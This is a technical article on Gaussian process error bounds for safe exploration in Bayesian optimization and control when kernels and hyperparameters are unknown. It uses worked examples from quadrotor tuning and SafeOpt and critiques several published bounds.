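# Gaussian process error bounds for safe exploration when the kernel and its hyperparameters are unknown

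## Background: how Gaussian process error bounds decide what is safe to try

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions. Given a few noisy measurements of an unknown function, it returns a predicted value for every input, the posterior mean, and the uncertainty of that prediction, the posterior standard deviation. Engineers use GPs when each measurement takes time or causes wear, for instance in Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best input of an unknown function in as few trials as possible. Safe exploration adds the constraint that the search must avoid damaging inputs from the first trial, even though nobody knows beforehand exactly which inputs those are. The usual approach puts a band around the posterior mean, wide enough to contain the true function with high probability, and allows only inputs where the band's lower edge is above a safety threshold.

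Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a small quadrotor this way. The controller had two adjustable gains, one multiplying the position error and one the velocity. In each trial, the team flew the quadrotor with one pair of gains, commanded a one-metre jump and scored five seconds of flight. The grid of 10,000 pairs deliberately included positive gains that certainly crash the vehicle. The team started from a pair, (−0.4, −0.4), that flew badly but stably. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started where its uncertainty was largest, at the unstable pair (0.1, 0.1). The safe method worked outward from the known pair and found good gains within 30 flights, without trying any pair that scored below the threshold. Instead of a model of the vehicle, it used a few numbers describing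 how quickly performance can change as the gains change, which the team chose by judgement.

### The posterior and the numbers behind it

Write f for the unknown function, x₁, …, xₜ for the inputs tried so far and y for the vector of noisy measurements. The kernel k(x, x′) is the function that fixes how strongly the model expects the values at two inputs to agree. Let K be the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the inputs already tried. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance are

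μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The measured values y appear only in the formula for the mean. The standard deviation σ(x) depends on the kernel and on where the measurements were taken, so a surprising value does not widen the band unless someone changes the kernel in response.

Two kernels dominate in practice. For inputs a distance d apart, the squared-exponential kernel is v·exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and the Matérn kernel that the quadrotor team used is v·(1 + √3d/ℓ)·exp(−√3d/ℓ), which allows rougher functions. The numbers that fix the kernel and the noise model are the hyperparameters:

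- The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which function values stay correlated. A short lengthscale allows rapid change.
- The signal variance v sets the size of the values that the model expects before it has any data.
- The noise variance λ is the scatter that the model attributes to measurement.

For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues set both lengthscales to 0.05 because they judged that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 gives very different performance. They set the prior standard deviation to 5% of the initial controller's performance and the noise standard deviation to 10% of it. They generally advise erring towards short lengthscales and large variances, and acknowledge that this requires more experiments.

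The alternative is to estimate the hyperparameters from the data, usually by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the measurements under the model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 110 hardware studies, warns that these estimates can be poor when data are few, as they always are early in a search. Many of the safe-optimization studies it reviews instead fix the hyperparameters beforehand, though it is not always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function.

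### Measuring a function's complexity

An error bound needs some limit on how wild f can be. The standard limit uses the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. Fix one argument of the kernel at a point xₙ and what remains is a bump centred on xₙ. Add up bumps with weights αₙ and the result is a function

f(x) = Σₙ αₙ k(x, xₙ), with norm ‖f‖² = Σₙ Σₘ αₙ αₘ k(xₙ, xₘ).

The RKHS consists of all such sums and their limits. The posterior mean is one of these sums, with a bump for each measurement.

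The norm measures how steep a function is relative to the kernel. For example, take a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and v = 1, and build a function from one positive and one negative bump of equal weight, scaled so that it equals +1 at the first centre and −1 at the second. If the centres are two lengthscales apart, the norm is about 1.5. If they are a tenth of a lengthscale apart, the bumps nearly cancel, so the weights have to be about 200 and the norm is about 20. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, express this relationship as an inequality in which the difference f(x) − f(x′) is at most ‖f‖ times the RKHS distance between the bumps at x and x′.

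A function's RKHS norm depends on the kernel's hyperparameters as well as its family. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 when ℓ = 1, 2.7 when ℓ = 0.1, and 1.9 when ℓ = 1.4. When ℓ ≥ √2, the function is no longer in the RKHS, so no finite bound on its norm exists. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that choosing the right family of kernels is therefore not enough if the hyperparameters are wrong.

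### The standard bound

Because the algorithm picks its next input by looking at the band, the band has to hold at every input at once and after every trial. Such a band is a uniform error bound. Suppose that ‖f‖ ≤ B and that the tails of the noise are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for all x and after every trial, where

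β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ)^½ / δ ) ).

The scaling factor β has two parts because μ(x) has two sources of error. First, even with noise-free values of f, the formula for the mean would not match f exactly between the data points. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this error by B·σ(x). The rest of the error is the result of applying the same formula to the noise.

Bounding the noise is harder, since each input depends on the noise in earlier measurements. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derived a bound for finite-dimensional linear models. They construct an exponential of the accumulated noise along one direction so that its expected value never exceeds 1. They average it over all directions with Gaussian weights, then apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1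 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A stopping-time argument extends the result from one trial to all of them. The averaging step is a Gaussian integral, which produces the determinant to the power ½. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a simplified proof for infinite-dimensional spaces, which GPs require, and obtain the same square root. They credit that version to Abbasi-Yadkori and remark that the literature had largely overlooked it.

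The exponent is worth checking because papers print the formula differently. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) omit the ½, although the next line of their derivation implies it. The omission is safe because the determinant is never below 1, so leaving out the ½ can only widen the band. For example, with ln det(I + K/λ) = 20 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 6.8 when 5.1 would be enough.

A more dangerous discrepancy is in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021), which gives the noise term as R·√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ), where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ. It doesn't divide the term by √λ or the matrix K by λ. An example with one measurement shows that this is wrong for small λ. Let f be zero everywhere, so that B = 0 is correct, and measure once at an input x with k(x, x) = 1, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and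 λ = 0.01. The posterior mean at x is then almost equal to the noise, which is typically around 0.1 in size, but the printed band has a half-width of only 0.026. The band fails about 80% of the time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time. With both divisions, as in the standard bound above, the half-width is 0.32, which is wide enough to keep the failure rate below 5%. The 2024 paper includes both divisions.

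Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use a version that does not depend on the data collected, β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))). Here γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of the same number of inputs. This version is simpler to analyse but wider, and γ is awkward to compute. It was still a large improvement on the bound Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2010, which has √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) in place of β. With B = R = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, the 2010 formula gives a factor above 1,100 and the 2017 formula about 6.3.

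What the user has to know differs a good deal from symbol to symbol:

| Symbol | Meaning | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| k | Kernel, with its lengthscale and signal variance | A kernel whose RKHS contains f |
| B | Upper bound on ‖f‖ | A complexity limit for f under that exact kernel |
| R | Size of the noise | Knowledge of the sensor; noise confined to [−R, R] qualifies |
| λ | Noise variance in the GP formulas | A free choice: any positive value leaves the bound valid but changes its width |
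| δ | Tolerated probability of failure | A decision |
| K | Kernel values between tried inputs | Nothing beyond k and the data |

Engineers usually know R, and they can estimate it fairly well from repeated trials at one safe input. The kernel and B are harder to determine. Few engineers could state the RKHS norm of a quadrotor's performance function, and Fiedler and colleagues regard the assumption of a known B as a central obstacle to using these methods in practice.

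### Two meanings of "with probability 1 − δ"

The bound above is a frequentist guarantee, meaning that f is a fixed function and only the noise is random. If the whole experiment were repeated many times on the same machine, the band would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

A Bayesian guarantee treats f as a random draw from the GP prior, so its probability averages over functions as well as noise. A band with 95% coverage in this sense can still fail nearly every time on a particular machine if such machines are rare under the prior. Fiedler and colleagues argue that control with safety guarantees needs a frequentist guarantee, because the engineer faces a single system. On this view, the GP is a tool for computing the bounds. Chowdhury and Gopalan state that the prior is only an aid to designing the algorithm and has nothing to do with how the rewards arise.

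The frequentist guarantee requires a bound B on the function's RKHS norm, while the Bayesian guarantee assumes that the function is drawn from the GP prior. Neither guarantee implies the other, since a function drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel has, with probability one, infinite norm in that kernel's RKHS. Both guarantees depend on the kernel and its hyperparameters.

### One round of SafeOpt

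SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, remains the standard algorithm for optimizing an unknown function while trying only safe inputs. It starts from at least one input already known to be safe. The lower and upper edges of the band are l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), and h is the safety threshold. In the version Berkenkamp and colleagues used, each round runs as follows.

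1. Compute the safe set, all inputs with l(x) ≥ h. The threshold has to lie somewhat below the performance of the starting input, or no neighbour can ever qualify.
2. Find the potential maximizers: safe inputs whose upper edge u(x) is at least as high as the best lower edge. Any other safe input is already out of the running for the optimum.
3. Find the potential expanders. For each safe input, pretend that a noise-free measurement there returned the optimistic value u(x), recompute the band, and check whether any input outside the safe set would now qualify.
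4. Among the potential maximizers and expanders, try the input with the widest band, then update the GP with the result.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and three safe inputs, A, B and C, have bands from 0.6 to 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 1.1. B cannot be the maximum because its upper edge, 0.5, is below A's lower edge, 0.6, so SafeOpt will try B only if it might enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt next queries C, which has the widest band.

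The original algorithm also used a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much f can change per unit of distance, and admitted x′ to the safe set only if some safe x satisfied l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because it was one more number to tune, so safety then depends entirely on the GP band. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety conditions at once and proves that exploration makes progress, assuming the band is valid. As long as the safe set stays the same, the algorithm keeps measuring where the band is widest, which reduces the uncertainty there, and after finitely many trials the safe set must grow if it can.

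Hardly anyone computes β. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications fix it at 2 or 3. These values may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but they aren't derived from a theorem. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs with β fixed at 2.

### The same band in reinforcement learning and predictive control

In reinforcement learning, a system moves through a sequence of states and cannot jump directly to any state to test it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) still uses the band, the safe set and the expanders, but computes them over states. It also requires that the system be able to reach a state safely and get back.

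Model-based methods apply the band to the system's dynamics. A GP learns the part of the motion that the engineer's equations leave out, and every function inside the band counts as a possible model of the system. The engineer then designs a controller that works for all of these models. In robust model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and replans after each step, the plan must respect the limits on the state whichever model is true. Fiedler and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the band misses the true function, but that a very wide band hurts performance and may leave no controller that achieves the task.

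### What goes wrong where there are no data

These error bounds depend on a kernel and a norm bound B that somebody had to choose. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and we have a single measurement of 1.0 at input 0. We use a squared-exponential kernel with v = 1, λ = 0.01 and β = 2 to decide whether the untried input 0.5 is safe. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the posterior there has mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.80. The lower edge of the band is −0.99, so SafeOpt does not try the input. With a lengthscale of 2 and the same data, the mean is 0.96, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the lower edge is +0.43, so SafeOpt adds the input to the safe set. If 0.5 is the right lengthscale, a function with a modest norm of about 1.7 can pass through 1.0 at the measured input and an unsafe −0.5 at the untried one. Under the lengthscale of 2, such a function would need a norm of at least 6, and the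 model assigns it very low probability.

Setting B too small also matters most far from the measured input. Understating B by 1 narrows the band by σ(x) on each side, which in this example is 0.1 at the measured input and close to 1 far from it. The mistake is therefore hard to detect from the existing measurements, but it can let the safe set include untried inputs that should be excluded. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations in practice and traced them to misspecified GP hyperparameters.

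## Worst case over a range of lengthscales

An engineer who doesn't know a function's exact lengthscale may still be able to give a range for it. For example, they may know that a controller's performance, as a function of its gain, has a lengthscale between 0.2 and 0.8. The cautious choice is to compute the error bound with the shortest lengthscale in the range. A kernel with a lengthscale of 0.2 can represent every function that the kernels with longer lengthscales can, so a band computed at 0.2 should still hold if the right value is 0.5 or 0.8, provided that the norm bound B is increased to match the shorter lengthscale. The literature has not treated this condition consistently.

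### Why the function spaces are nested

The exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/θ), a rough member of the Matérn family, is the easiest case. For a function on the whole line, its squared RKHS norm is

‖f‖² = (1/2θ) ∫ f(x)² dx + (θ/2) ∫ f′(x)² dx.

The first integral measures how large the function is, and the second measures how steep it is. Halving θ doubles the weight on size and halves the weight on steepness. This lowers the norm of steep functions and raises the norm of flat ones, but the squared norm at most doubles. A function with a finite norm at θ therefore also has a finite norm at θ/2, so the RKHS for θ lies inside the RKHS for θ/2.

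Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved the general version. Let θ contain one lengthscale per input dimension, and let θ′ be no longer than θ in any dimension. Then every function in the RKHS for θ is also in the RKHS for θ′, and

‖f‖²\_θ′ ≤ (∏ᵢ θᵢ/θ′ᵢ) · ‖f‖²\_θ.

The proof splits functions into waves. For a stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference between two inputs, the squared norm is the integral of |f̂(ξ)|²/k̂(ξ) over all frequencies ξ, where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. A wave of a given size therefore adds more to the norm if k̂ is smaller at its frequency. Shortening the lengthscales stretches k̂ towards higher frequencies and multiplies its peak by ∏ θ′ᵢ/θᵢ. If k̂ never rises with frequency, the stretched version is at least ∏ θ′ᵢ/θᵢ times the original at every frequency, which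 implies the lemma. Squared-exponential and Matérn kernels meet this condition, but a kernel built around a preferred period does not.

The lemma is close to exact for functions that are nearly constant over a wide region, because they consist almost entirely of low frequencies. For other functions it overstates the growth in the norm. The function exp(−x²/2) from the background section has norm 1 at a lengthscale of 1 and norm 2.7 at a lengthscale of 0.1, where the lemma's upper bound is √10 ≈ 3.2.

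The effect of increasing the lengthscale, by contrast, depends on the kernel. Bull shows that a Matérn kernel has the same functions in its RKHS at every lengthscale. Increasing the lengthscale by a factor t multiplies the squared norm by at most a constant times t^(2ν), where ν is the kernel's smoothness (1/2 for the exponential kernel and 3/2 for the one in the quadrotor experiments). A user who overestimates a Matérn lengthscale could therefore still get a valid bound from a large enough B, although Bull does not specify the constant. With the squared-exponential kernel, there may be no such B, as is the case for the function exp(−x²/2) at lengthscales of √2 or more.

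### Why B has to grow

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) argued from the nesting of RKHSs that underestimating the lengthscale does no harm. Their Proposition 3 correctly extends the standard bound to a function f from another kernel's RKHS if this RKHS lies inside the model's and no function in it has a larger norm in the model's RKHS than in the other kernel's. In Proposition 4, they apply this result to the squared-exponential kernel and conclude that the bound "holds true without change", meaning with the same B, whenever the model's lengthscale is at or below the true one.

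But two different kernels with the same signal variance cannot meet the condition in Proposition 3. Let k̃ be the true kernel and k the model's kernel, with k̃(x, x) = k(x, x) = 1. The bump k̃(·, x) has norm 1 in its own RKHS and value 1 at x. In the model's RKHS, a function's value at x is at most its norm, with equality only for multiples of the model's bump k(·, x). Since k̃(·, x) is a different bump with value 1 at x, its norm in the model's RKHS is above 1.

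The proof has a gap, and the band itself can also fail, at least in higher dimensions. One example uses the function f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/(2 · 0.5²)) in ten input dimensions. This function has norm 1 at its true lengthscale of 0.5, so B = 1 is correct there. The band is computed with a lengthscale of 0.2, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The data are measurements of f from a very accurate sensor (R = 0.001) at 20 inputs, one on each side of the origin along each axis at a distance of 0.235.

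Each measurement is about 0.90. Under the model, each of these values has a correlation of 0.5 with the value at the origin, but the correlation between any two of them is at most 0.25. They therefore count as largely separate evidence that the function is high at the origin, and the posterior mean there is 1.61. The posterior standard deviation is 0.32 and β is 1.10, so the band runs from 1.25 to 1.96 and misses the true value of 1. Noise barely affects this result, so the band fails almost every time, although it should fail at most 5% of the time.

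This happens because B is unchanged. The function's norm is 1 at a lengthscale of 0.5 but about 21 at 0.2, and Bull's lemma bounds the norm of any such function by 2.5⁵, about 98.

The repair is simple. For a range from θ′ to θ″, define

γ = √(∏ᵢ θ″ᵢ/θ′ᵢ).

If ‖f‖ ≤ B holds at the true lengthscale and that lengthscale is in the range, then ‖f‖ ≤ γB holds at θ′. The standard bound with kernel k\_θ′ and norm bound γB is therefore valid whichever lengthscale in the range is the true one. Another option is to keep B and multiply the signal variance by γ², which divides every norm by γ and so satisfies the condition in Proposition 3. This gives a reason for the quadrotor paper's advice to err towards short lengthscales and large variances together, since a short lengthscale alone is not enough.

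*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) does raise the norm bound B, citing the same lemma. Its algorithm divides all lengthscales by a gradually increasing number g and multiplies B by g^d, where d is the number of dimensions. Since the lemma bounds the squared norm, g^(d/2) would be enough. The larger factor is safe but much more conservative than necessary. In five dimensions, halving the lengthscales multiplies B by 32, when about 5.7 would be enough.

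The 2021 paper has a later version with corrections, according to the readme of *UncertaintyBounds21*, the Data Science in Mechanical Engineering group's code for the paper. The readme does not list the corrections or mention Proposition 4. The corrections probably include the noise term, since Fiedler and colleagues printed it correctly in 2024.

### Testing both kinds of error

The 2021 paper also tests wrong lengthscales, and the results are consistent with this. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions on [−1, 1], each with an RKHS norm of 2 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 randomly placed measurements, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They computed the band with B = 2 and counted a failure whenever the function left the band at any of 1,000 grid points.

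In the cautious case, the functions came from a kernel with lengthscale 0.5 and the model used 0.2. No band failed in any run, even though B was not raised. In one dimension, the lemma allows B to rise only from 2 to about 3.2. The average β in this test was 4.2 at δ = 0.1, with more than half of it from the noise term, which left enough slack to mask the effect of not raising B. The experiment supports using a short lengthscale, but it is weak evidence for leaving B unchanged, especially in problems with many inputs.

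They then swapped the lengthscales, so that functions from a kernel with lengthscale 0.2 met a model with lengthscale 0.5. For some functions the band failed more often than δ allows:

| δ | Failures allowed in 10,000 data sets | Average β | Functions above the allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

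Requiring more certainty, by lowering δ, made the result worse. The allowed number of failures falls by a factor of 1,000 from the first row to the last, but the band widens by only 20%. That would be enough if the function were in the model's RKHS and B were correct, because then only noise could push the function out of the band. Here much of the error comes from the model being too smooth, and lowering δ does little to correct that error.

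The average β was also smaller than in the cautious case, where it ranged from 4.20 to 4.88. A longer lengthscale makes the measurements more correlated, which lowers the determinant in the noise term. Too long a lengthscale therefore makes the error bound too small by reducing both σ(x) and β.

These counts depend on how the test functions were made. The authors built them from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, which produces sharp turns. When they instead added up randomly weighted bumps, the more common method, they found no function that exceeded the stated rate, even with the wrong lengthscale. A user who had tested only with bumps would have concluded that a lengthscale two and a half times too long is harmless. The counts may also be somewhat too high, because the paper's original noise term is too small at the setting the authors describe, λ = 0.5.

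### The Bayesian version

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) derived a robust bound under the Bayesian assumption that f is a random draw from a GP. The GP's lengthscale ϑ is unknown but lies between ϑ′ and ϑ″. For each fixed lengthscale, they assume that a scaling factor β (√β in their notation) is available for which the usual band holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. There is no norm bound B, so the argument has to use the posterior mean and standard deviation.

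The first step is their Lemma 3.3. For every lengthscale ϑ in the range and every input x,

σ\_ϑ(x) ≤ γ σ\_ϑ′(x),

with the same γ as before. The posterior variance is the smallest mean squared error that any weighted sum of the measurements can achieve when predicting f(x). Take the weights that are best for the short lengthscale and use them on functions with the longer one. By the same Fourier argument as in Bull's lemma, the mean squared error grows by at most γ². The best weights for the longer lengthscale can only do better, which gives the inequality.

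Theorem 3.5 turns this into a band. The user may centre the band on the posterior mean for any working lengthscale ϑ₀ in the range, for example the one with the highest marginal likelihood. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

|f(x) − μ\_ϑ₀(x)| ≤ γ (β + 2‖y‖/σₙ) σ\_ϑ′(x) for all x,

where β is the largest scaling factor for any lengthscale in the range, ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each part of the enlarged factor covers one source of error:

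- The product γβ covers the distance from f to the posterior mean for the true lengthscale. That distance is at most βσ\_ϑ(x), and Lemma 3.3 converts σ\_ϑ into σ\_ϑ′.
- The product 2γ‖y‖/σₙ covers the distance between two posterior means, the one for the true lengthscale and the one that the user computed.

The resulting band contains the ordinary band for every lengthscale in the range, and it needs only two GP computations, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation. Capone and colleagues note that the method extends to unknown signal and noise variances. The posterior variance increases with both, so the cautious choice for each is the upper end of its range.

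The numbers are discouraging. Take one input dimension and a lengthscale between 0.2 and 0.8, so that γ = √(0.8/0.2) = 2. Let β = 2, σₙ = 0.1 and ‖y‖ = 5, which corresponds to 25 measurements of size 1. The enlarged factor is then 2 · (2 + 2 · 5/0.1) = 204, about a hundred times the factor for a known lengthscale. If every dimension has the same range, γ doubles with each added dimension:

| Input dimensions | γ | Norm bound B = 2 becomes | Factor in Theorem 3.5 |
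|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 204 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 408 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 3,264 |

For a given range, the frequentist route gives a much tighter bound. With B = 2 at the true lengthscale, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the robust bound in one dimension has γB = 4, plus a noise term that cannot exceed 11 for 25 measurements. The total is at most 15, compared with 204. It is smaller because the band is centred on the posterior mean for the short lengthscale. The standard bound applies directly to that mean, so it need not be compared with a posterior mean for an unknown lengthscale.

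Capone and colleagues state that their approach has no direct analogue in the frequentist setting, and count this in favour of the Bayesian one. They are right that a frequentist has no obvious way to narrow the range using a distribution over hyperparameters. But once the range is fixed, Bull's lemma provides the analogue, although it requires the user to know B and the Bayesian version does not.

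### Where the factor of 204 is loose

The second product, 2γ‖y‖/σₙ, contributes 200 of the 204. It is large because the proof has to cover the worst possible difference between two posterior means without using their actual values. With 25 measurements, the posterior standard deviation σ\_ϑ′(x) cannot fall below about σₙ/√25 = 0.02, even if all of them are at x. The half-width of the band is therefore at least 204 · 0.02, or about 4, although the measurements are only of size 1. With more measurements of the same size, ‖y‖ grows as fast as the smallest possible standard deviation falls, so the half-width never drops below about 2γ times the typical measured value. If the safety threshold is zero, a band this wide could exclude even an input that has been safe in every trial.

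Part of this looseness is easy to remove. One step of the proof bounds the squared norm of a difference between two functions by the sum of their squared norms, which is not valid in general. The theorem still holds because other steps are looser than necessary. In particular, the posterior mean for a given lengthscale has an RKHS norm of at most ‖y‖/(2σₙ) at that lengthscale, half of what the proof assumes. Using this bound with the ordinary triangle inequality replaces 2γ‖y‖/σₙ with √(γ² + 1) · ‖y‖/σₙ. In the one-dimensional example, this lowers the term from 200 to 112 and the whole factor to 116.

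Computing the disagreement between posterior means helps far more. Capone and colleagues point out that a user may evaluate the posterior means for different lengthscales in the range and, if the differences are small, replace the theorem's allowance with a smaller value. In the background section's example with a single measurement of 1.0, the posterior mean at input 0.5 rises from 0.60 to 0.96 as the lengthscale goes from 0.5 to 2. The largest disagreement over that range is therefore 0.36, while the theorem allows for 2 · 2 · (1/0.1) · 0.80 = 32.

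The other loose term is the γ in Lemma 3.3. Capone and colleagues report that the inequality always held with γ = 1 in their experiments with the Gaussian kernel, another name for the squared-exponential kernel. They present this as an empirical observation, but it has a short proof. A squared-exponential kernel with a short lengthscale is the product of one with a longer lengthscale and a third squared-exponential kernel:

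exp(−d²/2ϑ′²) = exp(−d²/2ϑ²) · exp(−d²/2m²), with 1/m² = 1/ϑ′² − 1/ϑ².

We start with the covariance matrix of the measurements and f(x) under the longer lengthscale, with f(x) in the last row and column. The posterior variance σ²\_ϑ(x) is the largest number that we can subtract from the last diagonal entry while keeping the matrix positive semidefinite. We subtract it, then multiply the matrix entry by entry with the matrix of the third kernel. By the Schur product theorem, the result is still positive semidefinite. Since the third kernel equals 1 on the diagonal, the result is also the covariance matrix for the shorter lengthscale with σ²\_ϑ(x) subtracted from the last diagonal entry. So σ²\_ϑ′(x) is at least σ²\_ϑ(x), and γ = 1 is enough.

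The same argument works in any number of dimensions, and in the five-dimensional example it replaces the 32 with 1. It also covers the exponential kernel in one dimension. For smoother Matérn kernels, it works only if the ratio of the short-lengthscale kernel to the long-lengthscale kernel is itself a valid kernel, which needs checking in each case.

For the squared-exponential kernel, a band is therefore valid if its half-width is βσ\_ϑ′(x) plus the largest difference between the posterior means. At input 0.5 in the single-measurement example, with β = 2 and lengthscales from 0.5 to 2, this half-width is 2 · 0.80 + 0.36 = 1.96. In the same case, Theorem 3.5 gives 2 · (2 + 20) · 0.80, or about 35.

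In their own experiments, Capone and colleagues also drop the disagreement term. They multiply σ\_ϑ′(x) by √2, the same factor they use for an ordinary GP, arguing that the theoretical values are too conservative and that the posterior means often differed little. The proof above justifies setting γ = 1 for the standard deviation, but not ignoring the difference between the means. In the ten-dimensional example, the posterior mean at the origin is 1.00 with a lengthscale of 0.5 and 1.61 with a lengthscale of 0.2. The difference is 1.9 times the short-lengthscale standard deviation, so a band of √2 standard deviations around the second mean would miss the true value of 1. Users can check for this with a few extra GP computations on existing data.

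## Worst case over a set of candidate kernels

A range of lengthscales doesn't help if the engineer is unsure which kernel to use. A machine's performance might vary smoothly with an angle, change more abruptly, or repeat with every turn, and each possibility calls for a different kernel. These kernels have no obvious order from most to least cautious, as lengthscales do from short to long, so the engineer has to combine their bands into one.

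### Envelope or intersection

Suppose the engineer lists M candidate kernels, each with its own norm bound B, and computes the standard band for each. At every input, the envelope of these bands runs from the lowest lower edge to the highest upper edge. If one candidate is right, its band contains f with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does the envelope, even if all the other bands are wrong. Only one band has to hold, so the engineer doesn't need to divide δ among the candidates.

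The intersection runs from the highest lower edge to the lowest upper edge. It is narrower, but it contains f only if every band does. Every candidate must therefore be valid, and each band must use a failure probability of δ/M to keep the total below δ.

For example, suppose a function has measured values of 1.0 at input 0 and 0.7 at input 0.5. The safety threshold is 0, and we want to know whether input 1 is safe. All three kernels below have v = 1 and λ = 0.01. The scaling factor is β = 2, which is about right if B = 2 and the sensor is very accurate. The periodic kernel, exp(−2 sin²(πd)), treats inputs 1 apart as the same input.

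| Kernel | Mean at input 1 | Standard deviation | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 to 1.02 |
| Matérn, ℓ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.19 to 1.15 |
| Periodic, period 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| Envelope | | | −0.34 to 1.19 |
| Intersection | | | 0.79 to 1.02 |

SafeOpt evaluates input 1 when it uses the intersection but not when it uses the envelope. If the squared-exponential kernel is the right one, evaluating input 1 can be a mistake, because a function with a norm of about 1.8 under that kernel passes through both measurements and equals −0.1 at input 1.

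In general, the envelope admits an input only if it is safe under every candidate's band, while the intersection admits any input that is safe under at least one. One overconfident wrong kernel is therefore enough to make the intersection dangerous. The envelope can instead be too conservative, because adding a candidate can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

Dividing δ among the candidates increases β only slightly by comparison. In the background section's example with ln det(I + K/λ) = 20, the square root in β rises from 5.1 to 5.3 for three candidates and to 5.9 for a hundred. The intersection is risky because it assumes that every candidate kernel is valid.

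Averaging the bands relies on the same assumption. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (Ramazyan and Derkach, 2026) averages the posterior means and standard deviations of several GPs, with a squared-exponential, a rational quadratic and two Matérn kernels. Its Lemma 3.1 requires f to lie in every kernel's RKHS with a known norm bound, and it replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). On a bounded set of inputs, the squared-exponential RKHS lies inside the other three, so f must belong to this smallest space. The method is meant for good average performance under varying operating conditions, and an ensemble may well help with that. In the three-kernel example, though, the averaged band runs from 0.09 to 1.12 and would also admit input 1.

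### Libraries in which every kernel is valid

A single norm bound can sometimes provably cover a whole list of kernels. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels* (Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges, 2026) proves this for kernels that differ only in how they stretch the input space. A warp w is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, such as a curve that spreads out the inputs near a narrow peak. Each warp wᵢ in a library of N warps turns a base kernel k₀ into kᵢ(x, x′) = k₀(wᵢ(x), wᵢ(x′)).

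Their Theorem 6 carries the norm bound from one kernel to the next as follows.

1. In the coordinates of warp i, f becomes a new function gᵢ. The norm of f under kᵢ is at most the norm of gᵢ under k₀, so it is enough to bound the latter.
2. For one reference warp, which can be no warp at all, the user assumes a bound B on this norm.
3. The RKHS of k₀ has to be a Sobolev space, whose norm measures the size of a function and of its derivatives up to some order. The two norms then agree up to a factor c₁ in either direction.
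4. Changing from the reference coordinates to those of warp i composes the function with a smooth map. Because the derivatives of this map are bounded, the chain rule limits the growth of the Sobolev norm to a factor c₂.

Multiplying the factors gives a bound of c₁²c₂B for every kernel in the library. The theorem shows that such a constant exists, but a user needs its value to compute the band. Many Matérn kernels meet the Sobolev condition, but the squared-exponential kernel does not, because its RKHS contains only much smoother functions.

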